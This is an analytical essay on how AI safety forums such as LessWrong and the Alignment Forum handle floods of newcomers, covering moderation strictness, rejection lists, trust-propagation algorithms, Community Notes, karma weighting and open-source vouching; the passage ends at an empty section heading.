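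A few months earlier, LessWrong had introduced rate limits, which cap how often someone can post or comment, as a milder alternative to bans. Ruby, the site's team lead, worried that some limits amounted to 80 per cent of a ban without feeling that way to the moderators who imposed them. That spring, moderators sent one newcomer a largely templated warning and limited them to one post and one comment a day, which left them barely able to answer people who replied to their post. When others questioned the decision, a moderator reread the newcomer's comments, found them mostly fine and lifted the limit.

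LessWrong ran regular threads where anyone could ask basic questions about AI. Ruby had considered turning all such questions away, but didn't like the idea of excluding beginners completely. The threads still need people to answer, and one member warned that when there are too many questions, they get no answers or get them only from other enthusiastic newcomers. Veterans can still be overloaded, but keeping the questions on a separate page does less harm to everyone else.

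### How strict should a moderator be?

Ruby described moderation as a classification task in which a moderator can mistakenly accept a bad contribution or reject a good one. Moderators can improve with practice, but at any given level of skill they can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Ruby thought the right balance depended on how many new people were arriving.

Suppose a lenient moderator accepts 90 per cent of good posts and 10 per cent of bad ones, while a strict moderator accepts 70 per cent and 2 per cent. In a quiet week the forum receives 20 posts, half of them good. During an influx it receives 200, a tenth of them good.

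| | Lenient moderator | Strict moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet week: 10 good posts, 10 bad | 9 good and 1 bad accepted | 7 good and 0.2 bad accepted |
| Influx: 20 good posts, 180 bad | 18 good and 18 bad accepted | 14 good and 3.6 bad accepted |

In the quiet week, strict moderation isn't worthwhile because it keeps out two good posts and less than one bad one. During the influx, it keeps out four good posts but also about 14 bad ones. Half of the posts readers see during the influx would be bad under the lenient moderator.

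The influx in this example changes both the number of posts and the proportion that are good, and the proportion matters more. If the 200 posts had the same mix as in the quiet week, stricter moderation would block 20 good posts and only eight bad ones, the same ratio as before. Volume alone justifies stricter moderation only if each extra bad post does more harm than the last. Ruby seems to have had this in mind, since the worry was that the site couldn't absorb so many weak contributors at once. The assumption is plausible, because a reader can easily skip one bad post but may give up on a page full of them.

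High volume can also make moderators worse at judging posts. In spring 2023 LessWrong's team was spending a couple of hours a day on moderation, and one moderator said that reading everything thoroughly and giving good feedback would not be sustainable. If haste led the strict moderator to accept 60 per cent of good posts and 5 per cent of bad ones, the forum would get 12 good posts and nine bad ones during the influx, which is fewer good posts and more bad ones than if the same moderator had judged carefully.

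Stricter moderation turns away more good newcomers, and readers never hear from them. A good newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of being rejected by the lenient moderator and a 30 per cent chance of being rejected by the strict one, whatever the volume.

### A public list of rejected posts

In May 2023, LessWrong started publishing submissions it had rejected. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that letting members judge weak posts wasted many people's time, but blocking the posts meant nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. The section keeps rejected submissions off the main pages but lets anyone read them, usually with the reason for rejection.

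The same announcement told newcomers they could now be less nervous about posting, because the worst likely outcome was feedback from a moderator instead of downvotes from many strangers. At least one newcomer, whose first posts had lost karma, agreed and would have preferred a clear rejection to "a death by a thousand cuts".

Many of the decisions in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* look easy. The log includes an author who offered a new alternative to the wheel and a comment that reads, in full, "Looks delicious." One member who browsed the list said that it hurt their eyes and increased their respect for the moderators.

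Other cases are harder to judge. One person asked whether computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut for predicting their outcome, might rule out superintelligence, and requested arguments or links to research. Moderators rejected the post for not addressing relevant prior discussion, although the person was asking where to find some. A moderator rejected another post with an explanation that begins "I can't tell offhand if there is novel stuff here". Like the strict moderator in the example, this one knowingly risked a false rejection to save time.

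The list holds moderators to account only if people read it. In the worked example, the strict moderator rejects about 182 posts during the influx, and six of them are good. A volunteer would have to read about 30 rejected posts to find each good one, and few people will do that for long.

### Membership by invitation

The Alignment Forum is much harder to join, because its administrators choose its members. Members and moderators can also promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the forum.

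A researcher who had published AI safety papers complained on LessWrong that the forum's membership process was opaque. The forum had what looked like an application form, but applicants got no reply. It didn't publish an acceptance rate or examples of a good enough record. Non-members could only post on LessWrong and hope the right person noticed. The researcher had found it easier to get a paper into an AI conference and discuss it there, and warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club.

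An administrator replied that membership was more like being a journal's editor than one of its authors. The administrators almost never invited anyone without a long record of what they considered good alignment work, and the form was only a way to send them information. They had rejected trial memberships because people hate losing something they already have. Explaining every decision not to promote something would take two or three full-time staff. However, anyone whose post hadn't been promoted after a day could send a message and get a straight answer within another day. The administrator received only one or two of these requests a month and could have handled ten times as many.

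The researcher hadn't known about the right of appeal, which supports the complaint. That right doesn't help people who don't know it exists, and there may have been few requests only because few people knew about it.

The researcher also asked whether their own record was good enough, and the administrators had already decided it wasn't yet. But the administrator admitted to a possible blind spot about research on making AI systems' workings transparent, and expected to feel silly about the decision if that changed. Such blind spots are a risk whenever a few people control entry to a young field. They can judge work like their own much better than work in a branch they haven't followed, so the people they wrongly reject will tend to come from the newer branches.

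### Quizzes and strict answers

r/ControlProblem, a Reddit community about controlling advanced AI, has used an entry quiz on the subject. A quiz avoids some of the Alignment Forum's problems, because everyone faces the same standard and learns the result at once. It takes up no moderator's time and puts off people who only want to leave one rude remark. But it can test only whether someone knows the basic ideas, which doesn't show that they reason well about them, and a chatbot can now supply the answers. The community has also discouraged posts that claim to solve the control problem or dismiss it as a non-issue. Many such posts are surely weak, but a rule against dismissing the problem restricts an opinion as well as a level of quality.

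r/AskHistorians, where people put questions to historians, judges the contribution instead of the person. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), its founder was a libertarian who started it in 2011 with a hands-off approach. The small community developed its own norm of detailed answers. Those answers attracted more users, until norms alone were no longer enough and strict moderation followed. The rules on r/AskHistorians now say that moderators will remove any answer that isn't "in-depth and comprehensive".

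AskHistorians moderators teach contributors as well as removing content. According to the American Historical Association, they often prompt people to rephrase badly framed questions. Members can apply for flair, a label beside the username that shows their area of expertise, by submitting three of their answers, on which they get feedback. The Alignment Forum's administrators thought they lacked the resources to give feedback of roughly this kind, though AskHistorians gives it to flair applicants and not on every contribution.

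Moderation is also thankless work. Gilbert (2020) studied the moderators and the community in *I run the world’s largest historical outreach project*. Visitors often interpret visible moderation as censorship.

An AI safety forum could copy AskHistorians' demand for in-depth answers, but it would have more trouble enforcing it. Historians who disagree about the causes of a war can still recognise an answer that ignores the sources. AI safety has fewer settled standards, and a chatbot can produce an answer that looks detailed. AskHistorians also keeps out arguments about the week's news by banning discussion of anything less than 20 years old, which a forum about AI can hardly do.

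### Telling people the rules first

Moderators can also try to prevent bad contributions instead of removing them. The best evidence that this works is an experiment on r/science, which Matias (2016) reported in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* and published in a journal in 2019. The community had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. For 29 days, software posted a short message at the top of some discussions and not others. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed readers, said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and mentioned how many moderators there were.

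The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments from people who hadn't commented there before. The moderators adjusted their software to hide which discussions had the message, so they couldn't treat comments in those discussions more leniently. Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 per cent chance of following the rules. The message raised that by about eight percentage points. It also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70 per cent on average, even though it listed prohibitions.

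Together, the two effects could give moderators more work. Suppose that without the message, newcomers would write 100 comments, of which about 53 would follow the rules and 47 wouldn't. If both averages apply, newcomers who see the message would write 170, of which about 103 would follow the rules and 67 wouldn't. The forum would get almost twice as many acceptable comments, but moderators would have to remove 20 more. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen. The extra work should be worthwhile for a forum that is short of newcomers, but it might not be for one in the middle of an influx.

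The experiment can't show whether the message made people behave better or attracted better-behaved people. The rules were also simple enough to fit in a sentence. LessWrong similarly shows newcomers its common reasons for rejection while they write, but "missing some rationality basics" is much harder to act on than "no jokes".

Other evidence suggests that rules needn't silence people. In *Shaping Online Dialogue*, Fang, Yang and Zhu (2023) followed rule changes in 967 popular Reddit communities for about a year and a half. Users then interacted more in communities that placed more restrictions on content. Moderators chose when to change the rules, so something else, such as growth, might explain part of the increase. When Reddit communities add a rule, people also talk more favourably about how the community is run, but this effect weakens after six months.

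### How Wikipedia drove off good newcomers

Wikipedia is the main cautionary example of keeping defences against an influx in place for too long. Its number of active editors grew from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then started to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes at least part of the decline to how editors had coped with the growth.

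As an initial check on whether newcomers had simply got worse, volunteers who couldn't see the dates rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The proportion who were at least trying to help fell from 92 per cent in early 2005 to 80 per cent in early 2006, then stayed about the same.

In early 2006, 6.1 per cent of these well-meaning newcomers had at least one of their first edits completely undone by other editors. A year later the figure was 18.2 per cent. Over the same period, the proportion still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent, and it didn't recover.

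New software made it easier to reject newcomers' edits on Wikipedia. Some programs removed vandalism automatically, while others showed an editor a stream of suspicious changes to judge with one click each. By 2010, these tools accounted for 40 per cent of the reversals of well-meaning newcomers' edits, up from none in early 2006. Newcomers whose edits were undone this way were less likely to stay than those whose edits were undone by hand. When a newcomer tried to discuss the decision, editors who had worked by hand replied more than half the time, while those using Huggle, a program designed for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7 per cent of the time.

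The rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 people were making only 16 proposals a year. The defences affected newer editors most, but Halfaker and colleagues found that newer editors' changes to existing policies were more likely to be rejected.

But the rise in undone edits can't explain most of the fall in survival. Even if every well-meaning newcomer whose edit was undone had left, and everyone else had been as likely to stay as before, the survival rate would have dropped only to about 22 per cent. The remaining fall, to below 12 per cent, must have other causes, which may include deleted articles and impersonal warnings. Other researchers have suggested that there was less left to write as the encyclopedia filled up. The study is also observational, so people whose edits were undone may already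 have been less committed.

Wikipedia shows how a sensible response to an influx can become permanent. Its tools saved volunteers a great deal of time, but people could use them without noticing the editors who didn't come back. LessWrong's moderators also use standard rejection messages. In draft guidance from 2023, they warned that they might not answer appeals and couldn't get into long exchanges. Messages from other members might be an easy way to keep more newcomers. On Wikipedia, newcomers who received a message from another editor were more likely to stay, although editors may have chosen to write to the more promising ones.

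### Rejected critics and the risk of groupthink

A forum that demands background knowledge may end up admitting only people who agree with it. LessWrong's moderators saw this danger and wrote in their announcement that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", but also that a lot of the criticism they received was poorly thought out or repeated old arguments. In a draft answer to the charge of running an echo chamber, they said they tried hard not to reject things just because they disagreed. They also advised critics to address members' reasons for holding a view as well as the view itself.

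The advice is good, but it is harder for critics to follow than for supporters. Most readers won't notice if someone arguing that AI is dangerous leaves out the usual objections, while someone arguing that it isn't must show familiarity with years of replies. A rule about prior discussion can therefore filter by opinion even when moderators apply it fairly. In the comments on the announcement, one member asked the moderators to tell newcomers that they were welcome to challenge the site's basic assumptions as long as they didn't repeat earlier arguments.

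The public list makes the charge testable. Someone could take a sample of rejected and accepted first posts, hide the decisions, and ask people with differing views on AI risk to rate the posts' quality. Comparing the ratings with the decisions should show whether moderators rejected sceptical posts more often than believers' posts of the same quality.

Rejected authors have described the process from outside, though each account gives only one side. One newcomer submitted a proposal for measuring whether an AI system was aligned with human interests. By their account, they were first told it was too simple, so they added detail, and then told it was too complex, so they simplified it. A moderator then said that the moderators had a policy of not reading it closely enough to decide, and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer tried a chat window, private messages,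 email and finally a public thread, after which the moderators banned them.

The newcomer concluded that the site was an echo chamber. When they told the story on the EA Forum, a reader looked at the rejected post and found its ideas scattered and very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked the reader for the honest feedback and said they would have edited the post if LessWrong's moderators had told them the same thing. The rejection may well have been correct, but one frank sentence explaining it might have kept the newcomer from spending weeks or months guessing at the reason and then leaving in the belief that it was about their opinions.

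### The ban of a veteran

LessWrong's longest moderation dispute was about an established member, not newcomers. Said Achmiz had belonged to the community longer than any of the current moderators and was a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. Achmiz often asked authors to define a term or give an example, and kept asking when their answers were unsatisfactory.

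Moderators first warned Achmiz about eight years before the ban. In April 2023, during the influx, Arnold suspended Achmiz and another veteran until they reached an agreement with the moderators (Arnold, 2023, *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*). Arnold wrote that both were probably among the five members with the most complaints against them since the site's relaunch, and that both had many good qualities. The moderators then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. An administrator had suggested offering Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment differently or less.

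*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, August 2025) announced a three-year ban from LessWrong. Habryka's main argument is that a critical question is quick to write, while an answer that satisfies readers takes, by Habryka's guess, about five times as long. Authors who don't answer look as if they can't, so one persistent critic can wear down many of them. Few people follow a long exchange, so a handful of committed members decide the votes at the end of it, and the author may mistake their verdict for the whole site's. LessWrong lets authors ban people from commenting on their own posts, but Achmiz argued publicly that authors who did so deserved criticism for it.

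Habryka also borrows an argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains *G* from an offence and has a probability *p* of being caught, a penalty *C* deters them only if

*p* × *C* > *G*

An offence that moderators can prove one time in ten therefore needs a penalty more than ten times the offender's gain. Habryka thinks that veiled hostility, phrased as an innocent question, is an offence of this kind. But such behaviour is hard to prove because it is ambiguous, and the ambiguity also makes moderators more likely to punish someone who meant no harm. The harsher penalty that the formula requires makes that mistake worse.

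Nine months later, Davis (2026), a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on the site, published a long rebuttal, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Habryka had reported that some authors found LessWrong unrewarding because commenters tore apart minor points. Davis notes that this complaint includes no claim that the commenters were wrong. One exchange Habryka cites concerned a post on yeast, whose author said the post gave readers enough knowledge to make cider. Achmiz cited instructions according to which simple methods produce poor cider. Habryka presents this as part of a hostile pattern without discussing whether Achmiz was right. Davis thinks that is the only question that should matter on a site devoted to correcting errors. Davis also argues that a milder remedy, the tool for banning people from individual posts, would have been enough.

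Davis and Habryka are partly concerned with different harms. Davis judges each comment by whether it is correct, while Habryka looks at how thousands of comments affect the people who write posts. A critic who is always right can still do harm if authors stop posting, but a forum without such critics may be pleasant and leave mistakes uncorrected. Sunwillrise suspects that blunt criticism drove authors away, and better evidence on that could settle part of the disagreement. Someone could check whether authors who had complained about Achmiz wrote more after the ban, though the surge in submissions during 2025 would complicate the comparison.

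Achmiz replied that there had been nothing to learn, only a disagreement with the moderators about how a discussion forum should work. Habryka had considered appointing independent judges for such disputes, but they would have been expensive, and Habryka thought committees tend to do careless work and protect themselves from blame. Habryka preferred to be the one person responsible, whom others could argue with directly. Members who still object can leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to put someone else in charge.

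None of the 2023 measures was designed for a case like this. An entry requirement can't stop someone who joined before it existed, and a veteran usually has enough karma to vote and friends who will protest. Such cases weren't new. LessWrong's *LW moderation* index lists a 2014 ban for harassing members with mass downvotes. Habryka estimates that trying to change Achmiz's behaviour took about 100 hours in almost every one of seven years. Moderators could have reviewed around 40,000 newcomers' posts in that time, at a minute each.

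## Reputation systems and weighted votes

When thousands of people join a forum, moderators can't read everything carefully and readers don't recognise most of the names. A reputation system can help by turning each user's record into a score that affects how prominently their posts appear, how much their votes count or what they may do. If the score measures the right thing, this restores some of the signals of expertise that are lost in a forum that treats all users alike.

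### Votes that grow with karma

On LessWrong, members with more karma can cast stronger votes. Clicking casts a normal vote, while clicking and holding casts a strong one. The table shows part of the current scale, taken from a guide by jimrandomh and others. The EA Forum's page on *Vote strength* gives the same scale.

| Karma | Points in a normal vote | Points in a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
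| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A contributor to LessWrong's *Vote strength* page recalls that the vote-strength scale was partly meant to stop rapid growth from swamping the site. One of the site's developers thinks weighted voting has helped more than anything else they worked on there. The developer argues that a Reddit community's highest-scoring posts are often just the ones that reached the front page and collected votes from passers-by.

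Fixed weights make it harder for newcomers to outvote veterans, but a large enough influx still can. Suppose five veterans with 1,000 karma each cast strong votes, worth six points apiece, against a weak post. If newcomers upvote it with one point each, the veterans win by 30 to 20 against 20 newcomers but lose by 40 to 30 against 40. In the earlier example of 100 regular voters who narrowly preferred a sound post to a flawed one, just over 200 newcomers who judged by tone could reverse the result. If each regular's vote counted for two points, it would take just over 400 newcomers, and at six points it would take just over 1,200.

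The five veterans also have to use their strong votes, because their normal votes total only ten points and would lose to the 20 newcomers. Once each newcomer has ten karma, the newcomers' strong votes total 40 points. LessWrong delays this by requiring newcomers to have a little karma before they can vote, but they can earn enough with a few well-liked comments.

People can gain influence by casting strong votes more often. A member with 100 karma who always casts strong votes gives three points each time, more than a member with 10,000 karma who casts only regular votes. Some LessWrong members whose strong votes are worth ten points say they rarely use them on comments, because ten points can outweigh everyone else's votes combined. But if members suspect that others are less restrained, they have a reason to cast more strong votes themselves.

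### A separate vote for agreement

An upvote can mean that a comment is worth reading or that the voter agrees with it. In June 2022 LessWrong separated the two by adding an agree/disagree vote to comments. *"Two-factor" voting* (david_reinstein, 2022) proposed the same change for the EA Forum, which later adopted it. Agreement votes produce a second number beside the comment but don't affect its position or its author's karma.

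Separate karma and agreement votes let voters reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Readers who lack the background to judge a claim can upvote a specialist's explanation because it was useful and leave the agreement vote blank, so the agreement score comes from a smaller group who think they know the answer. However, newcomers can still vote on claims they don't understand, and voters can still use karma to reward views they share.

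Some members found the change intuitive, and others found two numbers confusing. One long-standing member had a comment with a karma score of 8 and an agreement score of −9, and couldn't tell how many people had cast each kind of vote. The member minded this more than ordinary downvotes because it felt like being told they didn't belong. Strong votes also apply to agreement, and another member saw a single vote take a comment's agreement score to −10.

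Someone else worried that people who could click "disagree" would stop writing down their objections. That would seriously harm a forum that relies on readers to find mistakes. A more hopeful suggestion was to let readers search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement. People evidently valued those comments despite rejecting their conclusions, so the search results might be a good place to look for serious criticism of the forum's shared views.

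### Trust that passes from person to person

Another approach gives a vote more weight if people who are themselves trusted trust the voter. Software can calculate these weights, even though the definition sounds circular. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied a similar idea to file-sharing networks, where some users deliberately supplied broken files.

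Suppose a forum has three members. Ann divides her trust equally between Ben and Cal. Ben gives all of his to Ann, and Cal divides his equally between Ann and Ben. Everyone starts with a third of the total trust, and in each round they pass on all they hold, divided in those proportions.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
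| 3 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Eventually | 44% | 33% | 22% |

Two people trust Ann and two trust Ben, so a simple count would rank them equally. Ann ranks higher because Ben gives her all of his trust. If votes counted in proportion to trust, her vote would count twice as much as Cal's.

Now suppose someone creates 97 fake accounts that trust only one another. If all 100 accounts start with equal trust, the fakes begin with 97 per cent of it and never lose any. EigenTrust prevents this by starting all the trust with a few people chosen in advance, and returning some of it to them in every round:

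new trust = (1 − *a*) × trust received from others + *a* × starting trust

Here *a* is the share that returns to the starting group. If Ann is the whole starting group and *a* is 0.2, she ends up with 51 per cent of the trust, Ben with 29 and Cal with 20. The fakes have none, however many there are, because no real member trusts them. A large influx of genuine newcomers wouldn't change the result of a vote either, until members who already had some trust began to trust them.

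The starting group also limits the damage when a member makes a mistake. Suppose one of the fakes fools Cal, who gives it the half of his trust that used to go to Ann. If no trust returned to Ann each round, the fakes would eventually collect all of it, because they would pass none back. If a fifth returns, the fakes get 29 per cent in total, however many there are. If half returns, they get only 7 per cent, but Ann holds 59 per cent. Stronger protection against fake accounts therefore gives more power to whoever was chosen at the start.

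Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in computer simulations. When 40 per cent of users colluded to spread broken files, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad without a reputation system, compared with about 10 per cent with EigenTrust. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10 per cent. Without a trusted starting group, colluding greatly raised the attackers' scores.

Attackers did better if they behaved well some of the time. When colluding users supplied good files half the time, 28 per cent of all downloads were bad. In another attack, some users supplied only good files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied bad ones. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also found that EigenTrust performed poorly against an attack in which two kinds of malicious user cooperated.

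It is harder to tell whom to trust on a forum than on the file-sharing networks EigenTrust was designed for. Someone who downloads a broken file soon notices, but a reader may never discover that a persuasive argument was wrong. EigenTrust also assumes that people who supply good files rate others honestly. Applying it to a forum would mean assuming that people who write good posts are good judges of other people, which may not be true.

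Trust can also build up through luck. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest users who always downloaded from the most trusted source available. One user came to dominate the network, a different one each time they ran the simulation. Choosing sources with probability proportional to their trust largely solved this. They also reserved a 10 per cent chance of choosing a user with no trust, so that newcomers could earn some.

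A forum could similarly reserve a tenth of its front page for unknown authors. But someone with thousands of fake accounts could take nearly all of those places, and a flood of machine-written posts would have the same effect. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making people solve a puzzle to open an account, such as reading text in an image, but AI systems can now do that too.

One LessWrong member has suggested a personal version of trust propagation, in which readers name the people whose judgement they trust, including their judgement of others. Nobody would then have to choose a starting group for the whole site. But newcomers wouldn't know whom to name, and readers who named only people they agreed with would see little criticism of their own views.

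### A test on a programming forum

In *Expertise Networks in Online Communities* (2007), Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic tested whether such calculations can identify experts. They used a help forum for Java programmers with 13,739 users and about 50,000 discussions. Two independent Java experts read the messages of 135 randomly chosen users and rated each user's knowledge on a five-point scale, from "newbie" to "top Java expert". The researchers then compared these ratings with the scores from several ranking methods.

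Their version of PageRank, called ExpertiseRank, gives people more credit for helping someone who can help others. A user who answers 100 experienced programmers' questions therefore ranks above one who answers 100 beginners' questions. A much simpler method compares a user's number of answers, *a*, with their number of questions, *q*:

*z* = (*a* − *q*) ÷ √(*a* + *q*)

The score measures how far a user's balance of answers and questions is from what would be expected if a coin toss decided whether each post was an answer or a question. Someone who has posted 90 answers and 10 questions scores 8, while someone who has posted 50 of each scores 0.

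All the methods matched the human ratings fairly well, but the simple formula did slightly better than ExpertiseRank. The best programmers on this forum answered questions from anyone, including beginners, so whose questions a person had answered was a weak sign of their expertise. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a forum where people mostly helped those slightly less expert than themselves, ExpertiseRank was among the best methods. Forum designers therefore need to know who replies to whom before they choose a formula.

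The results may not carry over to AI safety forums. An answer on a technical question forum usually means that its author knows more than the person asking, whereas a reply on LessWrong may be an objection, a joke or another question. Programmers can also run suggested code, so wrong answers about Java probably attract corrections sooner than those about future AI systems.

The study also left out anyone with fewer than ten posts, because the raters would have had too little to read. During an influx, those are the people a forum most needs help judging. A specialist and a beginner who both joined yesterday have the same empty record, so no formula based on that record can tell them apart.

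### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't try to identify experts. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula used to predict how a person will rate a note:

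predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The first term, *μ*, measures how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous this rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, which are positive on one side of the main disagreement and negative on the other. Their product raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for the other terms. In the original system, a note needed an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40.

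The software infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings. It estimates all the terms together by looking for the values that best fit those ratings, so people who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoint estimates.

For example, suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1, 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.3. The table leaves out the adjustments that the real system makes when there are few ratings.

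| | Note that pleases one side | Note that pleases both |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Helpful ratings from the ten | 0 | 8 |
| Share of ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| *i*ₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

An ordinary vote would favour the one-sided note. If 900 more people joined the larger side and voted the same way, that note's share of helpful ratings would rise to 99 per cent, but its *i*ₙ would still be 0.2. This approach can therefore resist an influx that fixed weights can't, as long as the newcomers mostly share one viewpoint.

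Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) reported that the notes the system selected appealed to people with different politics and improved readers' understanding of the posts, and that people who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts. An earlier version had required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be helpful, and outside researchers had found it vulnerable to coordinated voting. Volunteers in the pilot needed a verified phone number, which made fake accounts more expensive.

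Representing each person's viewpoint with one number may not be enough. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that divided people least on this second disagreement and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a system that measures only one disagreement can't show that people on both sides of the other found a note helpful.

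An AI safety forum could use the formula to find comments that both worried and sceptical readers value. Members may also disagree about whether to slow AI development or how to do the research. The software also needs enough ratings from each side. X published 7.76 per cent of the notes written in Greek script, but 10.85 per cent of all notes. After allowing for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, which suggests that the community had too few raters. A forum with few active sceptics would likewise get too few ratings from that side.

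Agreement between opposing sides is also a poor test of a claim that only one of them can assess. In Field's survey, most respondents from machine learning knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. If only alignment researchers can tell that a comment on that subject is correct, the formula may treat its support as one-sided and rank it below a vaguer comment that both sides like.

### Credentials and forecasting records

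AskHistorians awards flair for good answers, but a forum could also award it for formal qualifications. Moderators could privately verify a member's job or publications, then display only "published alignment researcher" beside a pseudonym. That label would help most with new members, who have no karma but may have years of relevant work. It would also be hard to fake with a chatbot.

A label showing a user's credentials has to be specific, since "AI expert" could mean either a machine-learning professor or an alignment researcher. Naming the user's employer would also show readers a possible conflict of interest. But credentials favour people with conventional careers, and someone who learned the field from public forums might have none to display.

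A forecasting record shows how often someone has been right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose eight of ten events happen. Someone who gave each a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.16, someone who was certain all ten would happen scores 0.20, and someone who said 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Overconfidence, which can impress readers of a comment thread, makes the Brier score worse.

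Forecasters' scores on only a few questions depend heavily on luck. If the events are unrelated and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the overconfident forecaster will do at least as well as the accurate one in about 38 per cent of sets of ten questions, but in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of 100. People can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so comparisons are fair only if everyone answers the same ones.

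Unlike karma, a forecasting score doesn't depend on whether forum members like someone's opinions. A heavily downvoted sceptic can still build a good record, and a newcomer can bring one from another site. But questions that resolve within a year are mostly about the next few models. A good score on those is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict how a far more capable system would behave, or can find a mistake in a technical argument.

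### Vouching in open-source software

Open-source software projects let anyone propose changes to their code, and volunteers called maintainers decide which to accept. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, says AI has made proposals much quicker to write but no quicker to review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check.

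That month the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which lets a project accept contributions only from people someone trusted has vouched for. Trusted members can also "denounce" people to block them, and each project sets its own rules for vouching and denouncing (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). GitHub compares Vouch to earlier systems such as the trust metric of Advogato, a site for programmers, which also started from a set of trusted accounts.

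When newcomers need a member to vouch for them, a community can grow only as fast as its members get to know people. That protects norms during an influx, but mistakes can multiply if new members may vouch for others. Suppose one in ten of good members' vouches goes to a bad candidate, and bad members vouch only for other bad candidates. If everyone vouches equally often, 90 per cent of the first group admitted will be good, but only 81 per cent of the people they admit and 73 per cent of the group after that.

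rosslazer, in *Show HN*, describes an index that combines the vouch lists of many projects into one score per person. Vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's equivalent of upvotes, count for more. The next step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. This would save good contributors from having to prove themselves again at every project, but a careless maintainer of one popular project could then let someone into many others. It also relies on popularity to decide whose judgement counts.

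Another project, Archestra, introduced a five-step procedure for new contributors and blocked everyone who hadn't completed it from reporting problems, proposing code or commenting. Archestra's *Only responsible AI* calls this "a nuclear option". GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors. Someone who can't comment can't impress a person who might vouch for them.

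An AI safety forum could avoid that by letting unvouched people post in a separate section, much as LessWrong sends basic questions to their own threads. Veterans would still have to read that section. They would also find it harder than software maintainers do to decide whom to vouch for. A maintainer can test a small piece of code, but a newcomer's first comment on alignment may show little more than a good writing style.

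### Does karma measure expertise?

Karma rises with every upvote, so people who post often gain more of it. Someone who writes 20 comments a week and gains three points from each will have 1,000 karma in about four months, which gives them a six-point strong vote. An EA Forum member objected to having about three and a half times the voting power of an academic who was too busy with a successful career to post much. The member compared the system to long job interviews, which favour people whose time is worth less.

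Posts with a wide audience earn more karma, as a commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* points out. A researcher who writes three specialist posts a year may therefore have less voting power on technical work than someone who comments on the week's news every day.

Another EA Forum member suggested taking into account the average score of each person's posts and comments. That would reduce the advantage of writing a lot, but it would discourage people from posting anything unpopular or of narrow interest, since one low score would pull down their average.

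The Java study gives karma some support, because even a count of each user's answers matched the experts' ratings fairly well. People who contribute a lot may know a lot, at least where others can tell whether their contributions work. Whether this is true of AI safety forums is an open question, which researchers could answer by asking specialists to rate a sample of members without seeing their karma.

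### Entrenchment, gaming and dissent

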